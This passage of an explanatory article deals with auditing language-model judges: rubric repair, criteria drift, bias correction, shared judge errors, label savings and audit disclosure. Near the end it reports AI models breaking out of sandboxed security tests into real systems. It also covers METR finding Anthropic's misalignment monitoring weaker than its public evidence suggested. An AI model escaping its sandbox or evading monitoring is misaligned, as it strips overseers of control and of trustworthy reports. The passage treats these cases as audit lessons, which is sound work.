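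The first of the paper's two repairs removes criteria that are poor guides to which response people prefer. The discovery method can select such criteria because it favours those that often separate two responses. Brevity, for instance, may distinguish many pairs even though people prefer the shorter response in only about half of them. The repair keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs. This raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, averaged over the four datasets, three judge models and two prompts.

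Most of that gain recovered accuracy that had been lost by using the original rubric. In five of the six combinations of judge model and prompt, judges were less accurate with the unrepaired rubric than with no rubric. In the sixth, the judge model often refused to answer in the required format without a rubric. Across the other five, accuracy averaged 68.7 per cent with no rubric, 65.1 with the unrepaired one and 68.5 with the repaired one. The gain also varied between datasets. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a single verdict per pair, accuracy rose by 9.3 points on one dataset and by less than 2 on each of the others.

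The shop would have to be careful with this repair. Customers may well prefer an answer that gives them 60 days, so if the staff kept only the criteria that matched customers' preferences, they might drop the one about the deadline. Roy and colleagues exclude firm policies and safety limits from the method's scope.

The second repair rewrites criteria. For each criterion, a language model receives examples of right and wrong verdicts and chooses from seven kinds of edit. It can state when the criterion applies, name features that earn no credit, cap the score after a serious error, split the criterion, replace an abstract quality with something observable, describe a known false positive, or make one requirement a condition for the rest. The new text can have at most 150 words. Roy and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it lowered the fool rate without reducing reliability on items they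 had set aside for this test.

The rewrites cut the average fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, while agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the condition on reliability, the fool rate fell to 29.9 per cent and agreement to 0.488. Accuracy at predicting people's choices stayed at about 65 per cent in both cases, so this repair cannot replace the first.

The shop's staff could rewrite their deadline criterion in the same way.

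| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Before | The answer gives the right deadline. |
| After | Apply this criterion only if the customer asks about a return. The answer gives the deadline in the attached policy page and explains what it means for this customer's order. Copying the policy does not count unless the customer asked for the exact terms. |

The new text states when the criterion applies, requires something a reader can observe, and specifies a feature that earns no credit. A ban on promising things the policy doesn't offer, such as a free replacement, belongs in a separate criterion so that each criterion still covers a single behaviour.

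Extra detail can also make a criterion easier to exploit. AgentEval's four general criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance) had a lower fool rate than PReMISE's more specific criteria did before they were repaired. Roy and colleagues attribute this to a precise criterion giving an attacker a precise target. After adding detail to a criterion, the staff should therefore check it for new loopholes as well as for the original fault.

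### Rubrics written by language models

Writing criteria takes time, and many teams now leave it to a language model. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the research on rubrics and conclude that a poor rubric can do more harm than none. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent with rubrics that a model had generated in a simple way. In another, with 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27 per cent.

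According to the survey, model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. They often leave out requirements that people take for granted, such as whether a plan is feasible or safe, and giving the model more computing time doesn't fix this. For the shop, a model might propose a criterion about clear headings but none about promises the shop can't keep. Different models also produce quite different rubrics for the same purpose, so a team should test a generated rubric with the judge model that will use it.

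With little effort, the team can also judge the calibration set once without a rubric. If the rubric doesn't improve on that result, the team has no grounds to claim that it makes the verdicts more accurate, but may still want to use it because it shows where an answer fell short.

Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, some possible standard of quality is uncorrelated with the list's scores. This is a reason to test the shop's rubric again before using it for something else, such as complaints about damaged goods, though it doesn't mean the rubric fails on questions about returns.

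### Standards that change during grading

People often don't know exactly what they want from an answer until they have read a few. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in 2024. Graders need criteria to judge outputs, but they change those criteria in response to the outputs they see.

Suppose the shop's staff have been passing answers that give the returns period as "a month". The 120th answer is for a customer whose parcel arrived on 31 January. "A month" suggests a deadline of 28 February, but the policy allows returns until 2 March, so the staff decide to fail answers that say "a month" from now on. Their first 119 labels follow the old standard, so they need to find the earlier answers that used the phrase and grade them again. Otherwise, the evaluator will appear to make mistakes whichever standard it applies.

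The entry in the evaluator record might read: "'A month' now fails, because it can give the customer the wrong date. We regraded nine earlier answers." Recording the reason matters because a team could also change its criteria until its preferred version of the assistant comes out ahead. Staff can guard against this by settling the new wording before they see how it affects the scores.

Some tools make it easier to notice when a criterion needs to change. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes one from IBM, which more than 700 people at the company had used. The user writes a criterion and enters a few outputs with the verdict they expect for each. The tool shows the judge model's verdict beside the expected one, with a short explanation. It also runs each judgement twice with the options in a different order and warns the user if the verdict changes. Once satisfied,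 the user can export the criterion and apply it to a large dataset.

In one of the paper's examples, the outputs are summaries of a news story about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. The user expects one summary to pass, but the judge model fails it, partly because the summary copies the article's first two paragraphs. The user then has to decide whether the judge model is wrong or copying should count as a fault, much as the shop's staff did with the policy page.

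Ashktorab and colleagues found that some users fitted their criteria too closely to a single example, while others wrote criteria so vague that the judge model had to interpret the key terms. A tool that invites people to refine a criterion until the verdicts on the screen look right could encourage the first mistake. The remedy is to test the finished criterion on outputs the user has not yet seen.

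### Corrections outside the rubric

Rewording a rubric won't remove every bias. Statistical correction can fix an average score but not the individual verdicts. Three recent methods try to improve the individual verdicts or ratings without changing the rubric.

The first approach adds a separate bias detector. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a detector trained to read a judge model's verdict and decide whether it looks biased. If it does, the detector writes an analysis and the judge reconsiders. On tests built to trigger particular biases, a detector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight judge models by an average of 18.5 points.

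Those tests were extreme. In the length test, the right option was just a final answer of about 2 tokens, while the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. On two outside benchmarks, the same detector improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on average, and some judge models became less accurate. A detector with 14 billion parameters added 5 to 11 points.

The detector's analysis helped much more than its warning. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72 to 76 per cent with the warning alone, and to 91 per cent with both the warning and the analysis. The analysis also compares the two answers, so part of the gain may come from a second opinion about which one is right.

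Yang and colleagues also show that a correction can pass a test for the wrong reason. They trained another version of the detector on yes-or-no labels alone, and it did well on the original test, where the right answer was always the shorter one. On a new set in which the longer answer was always right, its accuracy fell to zero. The version that had learned to write an analysis still did well. A team that corrects a length bias should include test cases in which the longer answer is better.

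The second method adjusts several judges towards their consensus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. It adds a small neural network that also uses how closely each answer resembles what the judge model would have written itself, so it can give less weight to comparisons that look biased. The network learns without human labels, by pulling each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

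On 100 questions that people had also rated, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63 per cent, and their average correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. A plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89. The method is therefore most useful to a team that can't run ten judges every time.

Consensus is a poor target when most judges share a bias, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They give a simplified model in which each judge's error moves part of the way towards the average error:

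new error = α × old error + (1 − α) × average error

With α at one half, three judges with errors of +2, −2 and 0 points end up with errors of +1, −1 and 0, so the total size of the errors falls from 4 to 2. If the errors start at +2, +2 and 0, they become about +1.7, +1.7 and +0.7. The total is still 4, and the judge that was accurate now scores about 0.7 points too high.

An experiment in the same paper shows that tracking only agreement between judges can lead a team to choose a worse version of an evaluator. When the researchers removed the information about the judges' own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than before any correction.

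In the third method, a second model reviews the first one's reasoning and then gives its own verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* using multiple-choice questions with an added cue, such as a claim that most people chose a certain option. Qwen2.5-72B always answered first, and the reviewer received no warning about the cue. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

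| Reviewer | Claimed majority view | Claimed expert view | Irrelevant remark | User's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o was the best reviewer for the first two cues and GLM-5 was the best for the user's opinion, but no reviewer helped with the irrelevant remark. A badly matched reviewer could greatly reduce accuracy. Kimi got 87.5 per cent right on the majority cue when it answered alone, but only 40 per cent as a reviewer. The first model's mistaken reasoning may have swayed Kimi, much as false expert notes swayed the judges that Brown and colleagues tested.

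Wang and colleagues then used half of the questions to choose a reviewer for each cue and tested the choices on the other half. Accuracy averaged 88.4 per cent, against 82.4 with GPT-4o as the reviewer every time and 80.5 with no reviewer. But Kimi alone had averaged 88.6 per cent on the full set, so a team that can replace its judge model might do as well without any reviewer. To use the selection rule, a team must also know in advance which bias is at work, and a shop reading ordinary customer conversations usually won't. The best reviewer for one kind of task may not suit another. When the models had to choose between two responses and the user stated an opinion, GPT-4o did better than GLM-5.

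### Testing the new version

A repair can work on the items that prompted it but fail on others. The shop's staff could test their new deadline criterion as follows.

1. Change one part. If they also switched to a new judge model, they could not tell which change had caused an improvement.
2. Use items that played no part in designing the fix. The staff found the fault in their 300 labelled answers, so they label 200 new ones before looking at the evaluator's verdicts.
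3. Run the old and new versions on the same items, and compare their errors on good and bad answers separately.
4. Repeat the controlled-change tests for other biases. The new criterion asks for an explanation, which might lead the judge model to reward length. Soumik's comparison of remedies showed that agreement with people can improve while a bias grows.
5. Score old results again with the new version.
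6. Give the version a number and record what changed, why, and how the tests came out.

Suppose that 140 of the 200 new answers are good and 60 are bad.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 126 (90%) | 119 (85%) |
| Bad answers failed | 42 (70%) | 54 (90%) |

Among the bad answers, 14 verdicts changed from pass to fail and 2 changed the other way. The standard-error formula from the padding test gives this 20-point gain a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 32 points. Among the good answers, 9 verdicts changed from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, a loss of 5 points with an interval from just above 0 to about 10. The new criterion catches many more wrong answers but probably also fails some good ones. The shop would probably accept that, since a needless human review does less harm than misinforming a customer.

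A test set can become less reliable if the staff use it too often. Suppose they try ten rewordings that make no real difference, and that simply repeating the test changes 16 of 200 verdicts, as it did in the padding test. The best of the ten will typically look about 2 points more accurate than the original by luck. It is safer to choose between rewordings on one set of answers and test the winner on another.

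Old answers need to be scored again because scores from different versions of the evaluator can't be compared directly. Suppose version 1 passed 60 per cent of the assistant's September answers, while version 2 passes 47.5 per cent of those same answers and 51 per cent of October's. The assistant has improved, although comparing version 1's September score with version 2's October score would make it look worse. If the provider is about to withdraw the old judge model, the staff should run both versions on the same week's answers before it does.

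The staff repeat the whole procedure when the shop changes its judge model or its assistant. To catch unannounced changes by the provider, they can run the evaluator on the same small set of answers every Monday before they look at the pass rate. If more verdicts have changed than would normally change between repeated runs of an unchanged evaluator, they should test the evaluator again before comparing this week's pass rate with last week's.

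## What a passed audit does and does not show

An evaluator passes an audit when its results stay within limits set beforehand. How strong the pass is as evidence depends on the claim people use it to support.

| Claim about the evaluator | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its verdicts are stable | Repeated runs on the same items, with the share of verdicts that change |
| It is free of a named bias, such as a preference for length | A controlled-change test that counts flips in both directions, with an interval narrow enough to rule out any bias that would matter |
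| Its error rate lies within a stated range | Independent human labels on a random sample of the work it grades, with separate results for good and bad work |
| It measures the intended quality | Agreement with careful raters, plus evidence from outside the ratings, such as what customers did after reading the answer |
| It will hold for next year's models | Labels on those models' work, once the work exists |

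Even the easier claims hold only within a margin of error. If the shop's staff padded 200 answers and no verdict changed, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. "Free of length bias" therefore means that any such bias is too small for this test to detect. All five claims also assume that the evaluator received the right material, which would be false if it had been given last year's policy page.

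### Agreement with people and the intended quality

In a position paper that reports no experiments, Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with human ratings establishes only convergent validity. A new measure has convergent validity if it agrees with an older, already validated measure of the same thing. Often, nobody has validated the human ratings of text.

Agreement does not establish other kinds of validity. Content validity means that the criteria cover everything that matters. The shop's rubric lacked it while it allowed promises of free replacements. Discriminant validity means that a score for one quality isn't picking up another, as it does when a polite answer gets credit for accuracy. Predictive validity means that the scores forecast something outside the ratings.

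Raters and judges can also agree for a reason that has little to do with the quality being graded. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests judges on answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on whether a Reddit user or ChatGPT wrote the answer matched the human grade 68.1 per cent of the time. The judges, which read the answers, matched it 65 to 72 per cent of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule. A team that knew only that its judge matched the human grade 72 per cent of the time might think the judge had understood the answers.

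Much of this criticism applies equally to human graders. If the shop would otherwise rely on its staff's opinions, an evaluator that reproduces them cheaply is useful even if they are imperfect. For some qualities, such as politeness, what careful people think may be all there is to measure. But this defence supports only the narrower claim that the evaluator can replace these particular graders.

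The shop can test the broader claim by checking how many customers write again about the same return. If 6 per cent of those who received a passed answer did so, against 30 per cent of those who received a failed one, that would be good evidence that the score measures something customers need. If the figure were 15 per cent in both groups, the score could fail to measure what makes an answer useful, even if it matched the staff's judgement on every answer.

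### How many human labels an evaluator can save

Validity aside, a team might hope that a good judge model will make human labels nearly unnecessary. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that it can't when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are good, A the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, and ρ the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Then

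if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

They also proved that any unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with the judge's verdicts needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as using human labels alone to reach the same precision. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it grades. PPI++ comes as close to this limit as any such method can.

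Counting the failures shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. The judge has made 100 mistakes, which is as many as there are bad answers to find. At best, it flags all 100 bad answers along with 100 good ones, so half of its flags are false. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and the team needs 556 labels to match the precision of 1,000. If the judge misses 50 bad answers and wrongly flags 50 good ones, ρ² is only 0.20 and the team needs about 800. For a model that fails a share f of the time, and a judge that makes exactly that many mistakes, the best case is

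ρ² = (1 − 2f) / (2 − 2f)

This approaches one half as f approaches zero but never reaches it. A judge that makes more mistakes does worse.

The shop's evaluator gives the correct verdict about 80 per cent of the time when the assistant is right half the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it yet. Even so, 300 labels combined with its verdicts are only as informative as 480 labels alone. If the assistant improved to 90 per cent and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, the theorem would apply and the evaluator would save fewer labels, because 300 combined with its verdicts would be only as informative as about 395 alone.

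In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, its verdicts less than doubled that value. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses. It also applies to human judges, so poorly instructed crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they grade save no more expert labels than a judge model would.

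There are several ways around the limit. If judging is much easier than doing the task, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the ceiling on the gain from two times to four. Checking whether an answer gives the right deadline may well be much easier than writing the answer. Sampling separately from easy and hard groups of questions can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely took the gain past two times for the strongest models. A team can also reuse error rates measured on an earlier model, but this assumes that the rates still hold for the new one, which is the assumption behind Fiedler's reversed rankings.

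Halving the bill for expert labels is still worthwhile. A cheap judge is enough for some purposes, such as picking the best few items from a long list. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a cheap judge, once corrected for bias, found a given share of the top items for less money than a leading model. The leading model found all of them for about 42 US cents, so it was worth paying more to find the last few.

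### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges is a weaker substitute for people when the judges share errors. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20 per cent of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on fewer than 1 per cent of answers, so a unanimous verdict is very likely to be right. If they share every error, a unanimous verdict is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

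*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev, a judge made by the company TypeSafe. Unlike a chatbot, Jev writes no text and instead returns a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch took its 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of essays, conversations and other texts, and looked at how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had judged the same items. The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, since each model has its own tendency to give certain wrong answers.

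More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 per cent. With Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of Jev's type, the figure was 86.5 per cent, against an expected 48 per cent. Taking the median verdict of a panel never significantly improved on the panel's most accurate member.

Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. Most of the sets had several human raters, and in those sets 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Faulty labels can't explain the other errors, because the judges also repeated errors on items where every rater agreed. The cause of those errors is unclear, and could include similar training data or rating conventions missing from the criteria.

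The result matters for anyone who uses one AI system to audit another. Suppose the shop's evaluator gets 20 of 100 verdicts wrong and an AI auditor makes the same mistake on 16 of them. The auditor would find only the other 4 and report an error rate of 4 per cent. Using a more expensive model as the auditor might change little.

Panels are still useful for averaging out noise. When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreements are an easy way to choose what people should read first. Unanimous and high-confidence verdicts need human checks too. If the staff have time to label 100 answers, they might choose 60 on which the panel disagreed and 40 at random from the rest. They would need to report the two groups' error rates separately, or weight them by group size, because the first group has many hard cases.

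### Carrying a result to new uses and new models

Using an audit's results for items or versions that the auditor did not test requires an argument, and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why the argument can fail even when every study in it is sound. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text. A law firm separately finds that its lawyers catch most of the errors in memos drafted by a tool built on that model. It is tempting to join these into one case for the tool. But the first study doesn't supply anything that the second one needs, and the firm's result would stand without the benchmark. In Reynolds's notation,

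Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for the inference C. Having enough for each of two inferences doesn't give enough for the two in sequence.

Sellers of legal-research software made a related mistake. They advertised their tools as free of invented material because the tools were built to look up real documents. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found invented material in answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

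To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the two ends of each join on five points. For the shop, the comparison might look like this.

| Point | What the staff audited | What they now want to use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 2 of the evaluator | The same |
| Population | Questions about returns | Complaints about damaged goods as well |
| Conditions | Typed messages | Transcripts of phone calls |
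| Outcome | Whether staff would pass the answer | Whether the customer gets the right refund |
| Period | October | December, with a longer returns period for gifts |

Only the first row matches. Each of the other rows needs its own evidence, and the staff can mark each one as supported, defeated or unresolved. Testing a sample directly is often quicker than arguing that earlier results carry over. If the staff label 100 complaints about damaged goods, they no longer need to know whether the results on returns apply to those complaints.

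A judge can penalise a new model for being better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge's own answers serve as the key. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Both models match the key on those 80 questions. The key is wrong on the other 20, so a model matches it there only by answering incorrectly, which adds 15 points for A and 5 for B. The judge therefore scores A at 95 and B at 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

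Real models don't overlap so neatly. When Llama 3 70B's answers served as the answer key for scoring ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. Still, a high agreement rate gives little assurance that a ranking is right. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of items, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so without further evidence it can only be trusted to rank models that differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95 per cent agreement, that threshold is 10 percentage points, but the best models often differ by only one or two.

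Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three judge models, each in three ways, on mathematics answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine cases, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points. The judges were small, and a judge that relies on instructions alone may be affected differently. The losses are modest, though, and a team that labels some of each new model's answers would notice them before they grew.

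### Who audits, and what they may see

Readers also need to know who did the audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit of an AI system report who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The paper scores 20 published evaluation reports on leading AI models, from developers and outside organisations, giving 0 for no information and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only 3 of the 20 reports described the auditors' backgrounds.

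These scores measure only disclosure. An audit by the developer's own staff could earn full marks by saying so, and a careful independent audit could score badly by omitting details. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, so practice may have improved since. Still, an audit of an evaluator should disclose the same information. If the assistant's vendor also paid for the audit and chose the 300 answers, the shop manager should know that before reading the error rates.

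Access can change what an auditor concludes. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which the developer Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Auditing these reports raises the same problem as auditing an AI evaluator. In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither.

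When an auditor gets more access to private data, more of its evidence may have to stay secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. One of those conclusions, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Outsiders have to take that conclusion partly on trust. An auditor who used only public information would be easier to check but would know less.

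New York City has tried making audits compulsory. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated tool to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary is public. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group.

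For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law did make some selection rates public, but an applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

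### What audits have achieved

Audits have found faults that nobody would have seen in the scores, and teams have then fixed them. MagicSchool's false alarms and the bonus points for bullet points are examples from ordinary practice, and Roy and colleagues' rewritten criteria were harder to exploit than the originals. In each case the team could measure how much the fix helped and what faults remained. Most organisations know much less about their human graders. A team can have an automated evaluator mark the same essay a hundred times overnight, each time as if for the first time, and mark it again with only the candidate's name changed. Human examiners can't do either, because they would remember the essay.

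Preparing for an outside audit can expose a fault before the audit starts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for METR.

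Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is an improvement, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

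An audit can also put useful limits on the size of an error without measuring it exactly. Suppose the shop's staff know only that their evaluator's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. If it passes 60 per cent of a very large number of answers, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the true share of good answers between 36 and 62 per cent. That range is wide, but it rules out a supplier's claim that the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more sophisticated method to build a judge's rates of true and false passes into the estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

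A good record also lets people dispute specific verdicts. Suppose the supplier disputes 40 of the fails given by the shop's evaluator. For each one, the log shows the criterion, the reason and the passage that the judge model relied on. The staff uphold 28 verdicts and reverse 12, and find that 9 of those 12 answers failed because they didn't contain the exact words "30 days". The staff can now correct the criterion and regrade every answer that failed for that reason, including those the supplier didn't dispute.

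The supplier chose which verdicts to dispute, so the 12 reversals don't mean that 30 per cent of all fail verdicts are wrong. A supplier also wouldn't complain about a bad answer that passed. Customers might, so the shop needs to let them challenge verdicts too. It also needs to keep checking a random sample for errors that nobody has a reason to report.

Auditors should be open to challenge in the same way. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the original and an update covering changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained how the two versions differed, so readers could see what METR had first said and what had changed since.
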